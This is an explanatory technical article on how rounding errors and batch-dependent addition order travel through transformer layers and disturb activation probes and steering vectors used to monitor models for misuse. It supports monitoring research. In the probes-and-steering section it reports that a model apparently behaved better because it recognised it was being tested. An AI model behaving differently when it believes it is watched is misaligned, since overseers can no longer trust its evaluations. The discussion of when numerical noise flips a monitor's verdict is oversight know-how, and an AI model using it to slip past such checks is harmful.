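# How Small Numerical Errors Travel Through Transformer Layers, and What They Do to Internal Monitors and Steering Vectors

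## Residual streams, rounding and internal monitors

A large language model computes each word of its output through billions of multiplications and additions. Computers do this arithmetic with numbers of limited length, so nearly every result carries a small rounding error. Which errors occur depends partly on the serving configuration, which consists of the number of requests the server handles together (the batch size), the number format, the routines that do the arithmetic (kernels) and the chip that runs them. If an operator changes this configuration but keeps the model's weights and the input text the same, the values inside the model still come out slightly different. A difference caused only by such a change is a benign variation.

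Benign numerical variations used to be mostly a nuisance for people who wanted repeatable output. They now matter for safety too, because developers run small classifiers on a model's internal values to catch misuse, and add vectors to those values to change its behavior. These values can shift when the server gets busier.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. It then revises that vector layer by layer. The running vector for each token is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations that most monitors use. In compact form, one revision is

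h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(norm(h_l))

where h_l is the vector that enters layer l and F_l is whatever the layer computes. The plus sign matters most here. A layer adds something to the old vector and leaves the rest in place, so an error that gets into the stream stays there unless a later layer happens to cancel it.

A layer, or block, makes two such additions. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes how each block in Qwen3, a family of open models, normalizes, runs attention and adds the result, then normalizes again, runs the MLP and adds that result.

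Attention moves information between tokens. It compares the current token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that token and earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights, and uses those weights to sum the tokens' "value" vectors. Servers store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, which gives errors a second route, since a rounding error in an early token's key or value affects every later token that attends to it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each token separately. It expands the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original length.

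The model normalizes the stream before both attention and the MLP. In RMSNorm, the common version, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, norm(10h) equals norm(h), so attention and the MLP receive the stream's direction but not its length. An error of length 1 therefore disturbs their input about ten times as much in a stream of length 100 as in a stream of length 1,000.

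After the last block the model normalizes once more and multiplies by a large matrix, which yields a score for every possible next token.

### Number formats and the rounding unit

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. Higham writes it as ±m × 2^(e−t), where m is a whole number with t binary digits and e is the exponent. The exponent sets the number's rough size, and m, called the significand or mantissa, gives its digits. The first digit of m is always 1 for normal numbers, so the hardware does not store it. Some sources therefore list 7 mantissa bits for bf16, counting only the stored bits, and others list 8.

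| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits (stored) | Rounding unit | Gap just above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 2⁻²⁴, about 0.000006% | 2⁻²³ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹, about 0.05% | 2⁻¹⁰ | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 2⁻⁸, about 0.4% | 2⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Language models mostly run in two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, which take half the memory of fp32 and suit the fast matrix units on modern chips. The two formats divide their bits differently between range and precision. Google designed bf16 on the view that neural networks need range more than precision, as the numerical analyst Nicholas Higham (2020) recounts in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic*. The format keeps the exponent of fp32 but cuts the mantissa to about three decimal digits, and it can represent only about 65,000 different numbers.

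fp16 has eight times finer resolution but runs out at 65,504, and some models go past that. When Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran Google's Gemma-3-4B in fp16, the residual stream overflowed. Every activation recorded from the middle of the network onward came out as "not a number". No monitor can do anything with that.

Matrix multiplication labelled fp32 may not use full fp32 precision. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2026), a page in the manual of the machine learning library PyTorch, recent Nvidia chips can run matrix multiplication in a mode called TF32, which uses only the first 10 mantissa bits of each input. This gives the inputs the same precision as fp16. PyTorch leaves the mode off for matrix multiplication unless the user turns it on.

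Floating-point numbers are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next, and the gap between them doubles at each power. In bf16, the gap is 2 between the values 256 and 512, and at 65,536 the gap increases from 256 to 512. Rounding to the nearest number produces an error of at most half a gap. Because the gaps grow with the numbers, this maximum error is a roughly constant fraction of the value, called the rounding unit, which is about 0.4% in bf16 and 0.05% in fp16.

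Some authors instead quote the distance from 1 to the next larger number, which is twice the rounding unit. PyTorch's *Type Info* (2025) defines "eps" this way. Zhu and colleagues also give fp32 a "machine epsilon" of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, while Higham (2018), in *Half Precision Arithmetic fp16 Versus bfloat16*, lists the rounding unit, 5.96 × 10⁻⁸. Both figures are correct, but mixing them when comparing error sizes across papers can introduce a false factor of two.

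### Why the order of addition matters

Take three numbers in bf16: 256, 0.9 and 0.9. The exact sum is 257.8.

In bf16, the result of adding 256, 0.9 and 0.9 depends on the order. bf16 has no values between 256 and 258, so 256 + 0.9 = 256.9 rounds to 256, and adding the second 0.9 gives 256 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives roughly 1.8, and 256 + 1.8 = 257.8 rounds to 258.

This is a failure of associativity, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls it the "original sin" behind varying model output. It doesn't make results vary by itself, since a computer that always adds in the same order always gets the same answer. Results can vary when the order changes, and on a GPU the order can change with the batch size, because many kernels lack batch invariance, the property of giving one input the same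 result whatever else is in the batch. PyTorch therefore doesn't guarantee that multiplying a whole batch of matrices gives a result bitwise identical to multiplying them one at a time.

The example overstates the effect inside a single matrix multiplication. Zhu and colleagues examined the machine instructions of the main kernels on an Nvidia A100 and found that most of the important ones do their internal arithmetic in fp32 and round to 16 bits only when they write out the result. Changing the order of addition therefore changes the running sum very slightly, but the final rounding can magnify the difference. If one order gives 256.9999 and another gives 257.0001, the first rounds to 256 and the second to 258, a full bf16 step apart.

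The example is closer to literal for the residual stream. Suppose one coordinate is 256, and the attention step and then the MLP each add 0.9 to it. If a server rounds the stream to bf16 after each addition, the coordinate stays at 256 and both contributions are lost.

Higham illustrates the same problem with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose true sum grows without limit. In bf16, the running total stops at 5.0625. Adjacent bf16 numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, and every term from 1/65 onward is less than half that gap, so adding it leaves the rounded total unchanged. In fp16, the total stops at 7.09. A residual stream is also a large running total that receives many small additions, but they number only in the dozens or low hundreds and do not shrink so steadily.

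### Absolute and relative error

The absolute error of a result is its distance from the exact value. The relative error is that distance divided by the size of the exact value. In the example above, the answer 256 has an absolute error of 1.8 and a relative error of 0.7%, and the answer 258 has errors of 0.2 and 0.08%.

With activations the exact value is usually unknown, so researchers compare two runs. If x_a and x_b are the activation vectors for the same token under two serving configurations, the relative error is

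‖x_a − x_b‖ / ‖x_a‖

where the bars denote a vector's length. This is the measure Khatri uses. It gives the disagreement between the runs and leaves open which of them is closer to exact arithmetic.

A relative error can also be small only because a few coordinates are very large. For example, a vector of 4,096 coordinates, each about 1 in size and off by 0.004, has a length of about 64 and an error of length 0.256, so its relative error is 0.4%. If one coordinate is instead exactly 1,000, with no error, the vector's length rises to about 1,002 and the relative error falls to 0.026%. The other 4,095 coordinates are just as wrong as before, so the error affects a classifier that ignores the large coordinate just as much. Many models have a few such massive activations.

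### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations. The simplest kind is linear. It takes an activation vector x and returns the sign of

w · x + b

where training on labelled examples has set the weights w and the constant b. A positive result might mean "this request seeks help with a cyberattack" and a negative one "it does not". Geometrically the probe is a flat boundary through the space of activations, and a given x lies at distance |w · x + b| / ‖w‖ from it.

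That distance determines when rounding can change the verdict. Suppose another serving configuration produces x + δ instead of x. The score moves by w · δ, and the verdict flips only if this carries the score across zero. So δ must be at least as long as the distance from x to the boundary, and it must point toward the boundary. A clear-cut case therefore tolerates much larger errors than one near the boundary. This condition concerns absolute error along one direction, which is another reason to treat a single relative figure with care.

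Operators like probes because they add almost no computation to what the model already does to produce its activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini.

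Production probes are more elaborate than the formula above. A plain linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, while the design that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3%. Their design computes weighted averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest as its score, which it still compares with a threshold. For a linear probe, moving the threshold has the same effect as changing b.

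The choice of threshold is partly a business decision. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They also tested a setup with two thresholds, where the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model handles the uncertain ones. In that setup, a small shift in the probe's score can change which system classifies a request, even if the final verdict is the same.

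The other reason to look inside a model is that its written output may become less informative. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the text will miss more of what such a model does, and Lindsey argues that this makes deploying activation monitors urgent. Linear probes are one option. Another is to translate residual-stream activations into ordinary sentences, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to do in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used these models in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

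A steering vector changes the activations. At a chosen layer the operator replaces h with

h + αv

where v is a direction associated with some trait or concept and α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to average the activations over texts that show the trait, do the same for texts that lack it, and subtract. A negative α suppresses the trait.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

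Rounding affects steering in two ways. The vector v comes from activations computed under one configuration, and the operator may add it under another. The addition is also rounded, as described above, so if a coordinate of the stream is 256 in bf16 and αv contributes 0.9, the coordinate stays at 256.

### One training configuration, many serving configurations

A developer normally trains a probe once, on activations from a single serving configuration. After that, the server's scheduler determines the batch size, and even the number format can vary. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) say that the same model routinely runs in bf16 on one machine and fp16 on another, because of a library default or an operator's choice. In their tests, the standard settings for reproducible computation made repeated runs identical within each format but did nothing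 to bring the two formats into agreement.

So the activations a probe reads in deployment always differ slightly from the ones it was trained on, and retraining it for every batch size and chip is impractical. Operators have to know which of the monitor's readings they can rely on to stay the same. Stability may differ between the raw score and the verdict, between early and late layers, and between tokens in the user's prompt and tokens the model has just generated.

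## Where numerical differences enter the computation

Two runs of the same text start from the same weights and token vectors. If every kernel did the same additions in the same order, every activation would match to the last bit. Changing that order introduces a difference, which rounding to 16 bits enlarges.

### How the batch size changes the order of addition

The usual explanation for varying output used to be that GPU threads finish in a varying order. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each one adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation.

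In September 2025 Horace He, writing with the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted that explanation and argued that it misses the main cause. His test multiplied the same two bf16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same bits every time, even though the GPU was running many threads. Some GPU programs use additions called atomic adds, whose order depends on which threads finish first, but the forward pass of a language model typically contains none. Kernel writers avoid them by having each core compute whole sums or by combining partial sums in a fixed order.

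So a server that receives the same requests in the same batches returns the same output. But the batches depend on what other people are sending, and the order of addition can change with them. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. That difference is small compared with the largest numbers being added, since each entry in the result is a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million, that almost entirely cancel. Still, changing only the batch size changed the result, and repeating the script gives the same discrepancy.

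Kernels change how they compute sums with batch size because they run faster when all of the GPU's cores are busy. With a large batch, there are enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle. For instance, a matrix multiplication with a 1,024 by 1,024 output, cut into the usual 128 by 128 tiles, occupies only 64 cores, too few to fill a modern GPU. The kernel therefore splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds up the partial totals, which changes how the additions are grouped. At very small batch sizes, the fastest kernels also switch to different hardware instructions, which may add in yet another order.

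Attention is the hardest case. When a model generates text, each request has only one new token at a time, so kernels split the long list of earlier tokens to process it in parallel. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) prints the code of a kernel that does this. If a request's stored tokens fill 64 pages of memory and it runs alone, the kernel cuts the attention sum into 64 pieces of one page each. In a batch of 16 requests of the same length, it cuts the sum into 5 pieces of 12 or 13 pages. If the other requests are shorter and the average falls to 20 pages, it cuts the sum into 3 pieces. The rounding in one request therefore depends on the lengths of the others in its batch.

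A batch-invariant kernel prevents all of these differences. Bao and colleagues require such a kernel to produce bit-identical results for an input in every batch that contains it, on fixed hardware and software. They examined 83 published kernels that AI agents had written and to which this property applies, and 19 violated it.

The definition covers a request's position in the batch as well as the batch's size. According to Thinking Machines, most matrix-multiplication libraries give a request the same result at any position in a batch of fixed size. This evidently doesn't hold everywhere, since *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that moving a text to another position changed the output scores of GPT-2, a small older language model, by about 0.00001.

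Caching can also introduce numerical differences, because some attention kernels sum over stored tokens separately from new ones. Suppose the block size is 32 and the server has already stored 80 tokens of a 128-token prompt. The stored tokens take three blocks and the remaining 48 take two, for a total of five. Processing the whole prompt at once takes only four, so the same text is summed in different groups depending on whether its opening was already stored.

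The best evidence that a lack of batch invariance is the main issue comes from an experiment that fixed it. Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different completions. With batch-invariant kernels for matrix multiplication, RMSNorm and attention, all 1,000 completions were identical. This result is clean, but it covers only one model, one prompt and one serving setup. The broader claim that varying load explains the variation at nearly all commercial services depends on those services sharing the same mechanism. Engineers found the work convincing enough that the serving engine SGLang soon adopted the kernels, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

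### How rounding at kernel boundaries adds most of the error

The batch-size account explains why two runs differ but not why they differ by so much. Reordering a sum in fp32 typically changes it by less than one part in a million, while bf16 activations differ between runs by far more.

Zhu and colleagues traced the larger error to the point where a kernel writes its result to memory. They did this work to design HEAL, a method that keeps extra precision at those points. They also counted instructions to measure how much of the arithmetic runs in fp32. In the matrix-multiplication kernels, 93% to 98% of the floating-point instructions were of one type, which multiplies bf16 inputs but keeps the running total in fp32. RMSNorm and rotary embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, first convert their inputs to fp32. Even to add two bf16 numbers, PyTorch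 converts both to fp32, adds them and rounds the result back to bf16.

For a single operation, Zhu and colleagues divide the error into two parts:

ŷ − y = [Q(F_p(x)) − F_p(x)] + [F_p(x) − F(x)]

Here y = F(x) is the exact answer, F_p(x) is what the kernel computes internally, and Q rounds that to 16 bits to give ŷ. The paper calls the first bracket truncation error, although the hardware rounds to the nearest value rather than chopping digits off. The second bracket is arithmetic error, which depends on the order of addition.

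To measure the two parts, they recorded the inputs to every operation in every layer while a model answered 16 medical exam questions, 64 generated tokens each. They then replayed each operation in three ways. One version ran entirely in fp32. Another was the normal bf16 kernel. The third rounded its inputs and outputs to bf16 but did everything in between in fp32, so it contained truncation error only. Call the mean squared gap between the normal kernel and the fp32 version E, the gap between the truncation-only and fp32 versions T, and the gap between the normal kernel and the truncation-only version L. The share they assign to arithmetic is

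(E − T + L) / 2E

The arithmetic share averages two reasonable measures of how much arithmetic contributes to the error: how much error it adds when truncation is already present, (E − T)/E, and how far it moves the result on its own, L/E. This share was negligible for almost every important kernel.

Attention was the exception, for two reasons. A modern attention kernel fuses several stages into one and rounds some intermediate values internally, so the measurement counts that rounding as arithmetic. The kernel Zhu and colleagues used also ran its internal multiplications in TF32 without warning, even when the rest of the model ran in fp32, so they had to request full precision explicitly to get a trustworthy fp32 reference.

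They also tested the boundary explanation directly by cutting every kernel's output in an fp32 pipeline to a chosen number of mantissa bits, from 3 to 22. The more bits they kept, the less often answers changed, and answers became almost fully stable well before the 23 bits of fp32.

### How a reordered sum crosses a rounding boundary

Zhu and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the failure to reproduce results is "strictly a kernel boundary problem". Their measurements compare a 16-bit run with an fp32 reference, whereas an operator who changes the batch size is comparing two 16-bit runs. Rounding the same fp32 number to bf16 always gives the same result, so truncation can move both runs far from the exact answer without making them differ from each other.

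The runs can disagree only if their fp32 totals differ before the final rounding, and reordering the additions can cause that. The final rounding usually removes the difference, which survives only when the two totals fall on either side of a rounding boundary, like 256.9999 and 257.0001 in the earlier example. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives an example from a matrix multiplication with 4-bit inputs. Two implementations decoded identical numbers but added them in different ways, and they returned 0.1630859375 and 0.162109375, which are adjacent bf16 values.

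Khatri measured both stages in Gemma-3-4B, using a single type of GPU and changing only the batch size (4, 8 or 16). The median relative error in the activations at the end of the prompt was about 0.00005% in fp32 and 0.49% in bf16, roughly ten thousand times as large. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, errors were about eight times smaller in fp16 than in bf16, consistent with fp16's finer resolution.

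A rough calculation shows how rounding can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Neighboring bf16 values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. If reordering a sum shifts its total by 0.00005%, the chance that the total rounds to a different bf16 value is about 1 in 10,000. A kernel that writes a vector of 4,096 values would then change at least one of them about a third of the time, and a model with dozens of blocks writes tens of thousands of such vectors even for a short prompt. Once one value has changed to a neighboring bf16 value, the next matrix multiplication mixes it into every output and shifts each by roughly 0.01%, which is enough to make about 60 of the next 4,096 values round differently. After a few more kernels, most of the numbers being rounded differ between the two runs.

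Khatri's figures are consistent with this. Two bf16 runs of Gemma differ by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% between a bf16 run and an fp32 run. If the two bf16 runs had independent rounding errors of equal size, the first figure should be about 1.4 times the second (the square root of 2). The ratio is 1.1, so the runs seem to share some of their error but far from all of it. In all 224 comparisons with 16-bit formats, results from batches of 4 and 16 differed about as much as results from batches of 4 and 8. To reduce the variation, an operator therefore needs a batch size for which the kernels add in the same order as they did when the probe was trained, and a size that is merely close to the one used in training doesn't help.

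In fp32 on an A100, at least 99.9% of the prompt activations of Llama and Qwen were identical to the last bit across the three batch sizes, presumably because the kernels performed operations in the same order for all three.

### GPU type and tensor parallelism

A batch-invariant kernel fixes the order of addition on one machine, but another machine's hardware may add differently in ways that software doesn't control. Matrix units handle a group of products per instruction. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), Nvidia's matrix units add the whole group to the running total with a single rounding, so the result depends on how the products are grouped. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) shows this effect on an AMD MI210 with a running total of 1 and two products of 2⁻²⁴, each half the gap between 1 and the next fp32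 number. When the products are at positions 0 and 1 in the sum, together they raise the total to that next number. When they are at positions 0 and 8, the total stays at 1, as it would if each product were added separately and rounded away.

Grouping also differs between chip generations from the same manufacturer. *Hawkeye* (2026) finds that Nvidia's Hopper chips add 16 products and the running total in one step, which differs from the scheme in the preceding Ampere generation. *CertiSum* (2026) points out that two implementations can each be repeatable and still give different results if each uses a different fixed order. Adding without intermediate rounding would give the same answer in every order.

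Large models often run under tensor parallelism, where each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix, and the number of GPUs can change the result. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, distinguish two ways to slice the matrices. If each GPU computes some of the outputs in full, the number of GPUs has no effect, because no sum is split between them. If each GPU computes part of every sum, the GPUs must add their partial totals together, and going from two GPUs to four groups the additions differently, which can change the rounding.

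The second kind of slicing is standard for the last matrix in the attention step and the last matrix in the MLP, whose outputs go straight into the residual stream, where probes read. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent the resulting differences, because they fix the order of addition within a GPU and the change happens between GPUs. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same math problems on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs, the outputs differed across the four settings. Other ways of sharing the work cause less trouble. Placing different layers on different GPUs changes no sums, and giving each GPU a full copy of the model amounts to changing the batch size.

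Yuan and colleagues compared several of these factors on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, measuring variation by the spread in the probability of the chosen token. Four GPUs produced more variation than two, smaller batches more than larger ones, and A100s slightly more than L40S cards. The researchers suggest that batch size matters because small batches involve more sequential steps. The split sums described above would be an equally natural explanation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

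### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can change which weights the model uses. Such a model replaces the single MLP in a block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If the lowest-scoring selected expert is only slightly ahead of the next one, a rounding difference can swap them, and the block then adds a different expert's output to the residual stream.

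Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing differs between two software engines running Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers to 2,048 math problems with one engine, then fed the same text through the other. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The disagreement between the two engines' token probabilities was more than twice that of a comparable model without experts. When Ma and colleagues forced the second engine to reuse the first one's routing, the disagreement fell by half, nearly to the level of the model without experts, so routing accounts for most of the extra disagreement. Two engines differ in many more ways than two batch sizes on one server, so the 10% figure is probably too high for a change in load alone.

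Routing changes seem to begin with near-ties between experts. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained small models repeatedly with the same data and seed but split the work differently across processes. When routing decisions that changed early in training were randomly paired with ones that didn't, the changed decision had the smaller margin in 97% to 100% of pairs. Increasing the number of experts from 8 to 64, with total model size fixed, raised the share of near-ties from 2.7% to 23%. This result is concerning because many current models use large numbers of small experts, although it comes from training and not from serving a finished model.

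The order in which the experts' outputs are added together also matters. In *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, Tianyang Zhu (2026) froze DeepSeek-V4-Flash at one layer, where a token had been routed to six experts, and tried all 720 orders of adding their outputs. Under one rounding scheme, these orders led to 10 different continuations of the text. Under another, the routing and the text stayed the same in every order tested. The experiment shows that order alone can change the text, but Zhu imposed the orders deliberately and gives no estimate of how often real servers would produce them.

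In some mixture-of-experts systems, the rest of the batch can also affect a token's output in a way that would persist even with exact arithmetic. If an expert can accept only a limited number of tokens at once, other people's requests may fill it and force a token elsewhere, as *DiFR* (2025) notes.

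## How an error passes from one layer to the next

A rounding error that enters the residual stream at one block passes through every later block, and each of them can enlarge it, shrink it or change its direction. Each block also adds rounding errors of its own.

### The error recursion

Let f_l be the whole change that block l makes to the stream, including normalization, attention and the MLP. In exact arithmetic the block turns h_l into h_l + f_l(h_l). In bf16 the incoming vector is already off by some error e_l, and the block's own rounding adds a fresh error r_l. The block therefore produces

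h_l + e_l + f_l(h_l + e_l) + r_l

If e_l is small, f_l responds to it almost linearly, so f_l(h_l + e_l) is close to f_l(h_l) + J_l e_l. Here J_l is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each coordinate of the block's update changes with each coordinate of its input. Subtracting the exact output leaves

e_(l+1) = (I + J_l) e_l + r_l

The identity matrix I carries the old error through unchanged, and the term J_l e_l is the block's reaction to that error. If the reaction is a fifth as long as the error, it multiplies the error's length by 1.2 when it points the same way and by 0.8 when it points the opposite way. This multiplier is the block's amplification factor, and it depends on the direction of the error as well as on the block.

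Applying the formula block after block gives the error at the end of a model with L blocks:

e_L = r_(L−1) + (I + J_(L−1)) r_(L−2) + (I + J_(L−1))(I + J_(L−2)) r_(L−3) + ...

Every block's fresh error appears once, multiplied by the matrices of all the blocks after it.

The theories below describe error relative to exact arithmetic, but a probe's stability depends on the difference between two 16-bit runs. Subtracting one run's recursion from the other's gives the same equation for that difference, except that r_l is now the difference between the two runs' fresh errors, which is zero where both runs round identically.

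The recursion is a first-order approximation, so it holds only while errors are small enough for each block to respond linearly. It also fails where a block's output jumps suddenly. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, an error that swaps one expert for another changes the residual stream by an amount unrelated to the error's size.

### Errors inherited from earlier tokens

The recursion so far covers only a single token, so it leaves out the route through the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. Zhu and colleagues separate this route from the other two by correcting the inputs of an attention step one at a time.

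They start with the 16-bit result, which the kernel computed from a slightly wrong stream and a slightly wrong cache. Redoing the same step in exact arithmetic, with the same wrong inputs, removes the fresh rounding error, ε_new. Replacing the cache with the exact one removes the error inherited from earlier tokens, ε_kv. Replacing the stream with the exact one removes the error inherited from earlier blocks, ε_old. Nothing is then left, so

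total error = ε_new + ε_kv + ε_old

This is an identity, so it holds for errors of any size. The MLP step has no ε_kv term because it processes each token separately. In the recursion for one token, the error that arrives through the cache is a third term alongside (I + J_l) e_l and r_l.

The amount of error a token receives through the cache depends on how widely it spreads its attention. Suppose it attends evenly to 100 earlier tokens whose value vectors carry independent errors of length 1. The errors largely average out, leaving a combined error of length about 0.1. If the token puts all its attention on one earlier token, it receives that token's error at full length. Errors in the keys change the attention weights instead.

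Later tokens reuse the same cached keys and values, so they share part of their error. Averaging a probe's score over many tokens may not cancel that shared part.

### An example with 32 blocks

Suppose a model has 32 blocks, its residual stream vector stays the same length throughout, and each block adds a new error of 0.003 times that length, roughly what a few bf16 roundings would produce.

If the fresh errors are independent and later blocks pass them on unchanged, they point in nearly perpendicular directions, as random vectors with thousands of coordinates do. Their squared lengths then add, and the final relative error is √32 × 0.003, or about 0.017. If all the errors point the same way, their lengths add, giving 32 × 0.003, or about 0.10. If they are aligned and every block also amplifies the error it receives by 1.2, the total is

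0.003 × (1.2³² − 1) / 0.2 ≈ 5

An error five times as long as the activation itself would leave nothing for a probe to use. It is also far outside the range where the recursion holds, so the figure means only that the computation has broken down. The same arithmetic for other amplification factors gives these final relative errors:

| Amplification per block | Independent errors | Aligned errors |
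|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 1.05 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 5 |

Alignment multiplies the final error by three to six, while raising the amplification factor from 1 to 1.2 multiplies it by more than fifty. The final error therefore depends mostly on the amplification factor, which is hard to guess from a model's design because 1.05 and 1.2 both look like mild amplification.

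The factor also determines which blocks contribute most to the final error. With aligned errors and a factor of 1.2, the first four blocks contribute half of it, because their errors grow through the most blocks. With a factor of 0.9, the last seven blocks contribute more than half. Real models don't have one constant factor. Zhu and colleagues report that the squared error grows roughly exponentially in five language models. They also find that the earliest layers contribute little to the final error, whereas with a constant factor of 1.2 they would contribute the most.

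### What normalization does to an error

Each block normalizes the stream before using it, so J_l includes the effect of normalization on the error. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, work this effect out exactly. For a stream vector x with d coordinates, and leaving aside the learned constants, the Jacobian of RMSNorm is

(√d / ‖x‖) × (I − x xᵀ / ‖x‖²)

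The second bracket removes the part of the error that points along x, because RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the stream's length. The first bracket scales the remaining, perpendicular error in inverse proportion to that length. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, √d is 64, so the perpendicular error keeps its size when the stream has length 64 and shrinks when the stream is longer.

RMSNorm shrinks the signal and the error by the same factor, so it never increases the relative error of the vector as a whole. LayerNorm, an older method that GPT-2 uses, can increase it greatly because it first subtracts the average of the coordinates. If every coordinate is close to 10 and they differ from each other by about 0.1, the subtraction removes about 99% of the vector's length. The error can survive almost intact, and it is then about a hundred times larger relative to what is left.

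In most current models, the norm of the residual stream, ‖x‖, grows with depth as blocks keep adding to it. Because J_l contains the factor √d / ‖x‖, an error of a given size disturbs late blocks less than early ones, provided the weights are no larger in late blocks. I + J_l then moves closer to I, so errors from earlier layers pass through with little change. They also become a smaller fraction of the stream as it grows.

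Rounding the stream itself, however, produces a new error of about the same relative size at every depth, no matter how large the stream's norm has become.

### How softmax can enlarge an error

Softmax turns attention scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights depend on the differences between scores. An error that is small relative to a large score can still be large relative to one of these differences.

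Suppose attention is split between two earlier tokens that both have a score of 50, and each score is off by 0.4%, or 0.2. If the errors go in opposite directions, the scores become 50.2 and 49.8, and the weights change from 50% each to 60% and 40%. A relative error of 0.4% in the scores has become one of 20% in the weights. Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that, to first order, softmax can multiply the largest relative error in its inputs by at most twice the largest score, here a factor of 100.

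Attention weights are most sensitive to changes in the scores when the leading tokens have similar scores. If one token already has 99% of the weight, the same change in the scores moves its weight by less than half a percentage point. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) shows that when the scores change slightly, the vector of changes in the weights is at most half as long as the vector of changes in the scores. Softmax comes closest to this limit when two tokens are tied. The limit applies to absolute changes, so it is consistent with the large relative changes described above.

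A change in the attention weights barely affects the output if the two tied tokens have nearly the same value vector. The output changes most when their value vectors differ strongly, and the relative error is larger still when those vectors nearly cancel, because the attention output is then small compared with the error.

Budzinskiy and colleagues recommend computing the scores and the softmax in higher precision. Kernels already do much of this arithmetic in fp32, but the queries and keys have usually been rounded to 16 bits beforehand, so the scores can be wrong before softmax begins.

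### Worst-case bounds

Budzinskiy and colleagues combine results like these into an error bound for a whole text-generating transformer. They assume that every operation rounds to the same precision and that each attention step has a single head, meaning one set of queries, keys and values, whereas real models run many in parallel. The bound allows each rounding to be wrong by the full rounding unit, in whichever direction increases the final error most. It limits the largest relative error of any coordinate, which is a stricter measure than the relative error of the whole vector.

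With RMSNorm, their bound on the final error is

(9ᴸ / 8) × u × (other factors)

where L is the number of blocks and u is the rounding unit. The 9 is 3 × 3, one 3 for each of the two steps in a block. A step carries the old error forward once, and normalization can let in up to twice as much again. With LayerNorm the 9 becomes 16. The other factors are all at least 1. They depend on the model's width, the length of the text and the matrices that produce queries and keys, and most of them multiply again at every block.

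For a 32-block model in bf16, 9³² / 8 × u is more than 10²⁷. No working model has errors near that size, and Budzinskiy and colleagues say they generously overestimated the base of the exponent. Their assumptions also don't fit a large bf16 model. The analysis requires the number of terms in a sum, times the rounding unit, to be well below 1, but for a sum of 4,096 terms in bf16 that product is 16. Kernels that add in fp32 easily meet this requirement, but they mix formats, which the theorem doesn't cover.

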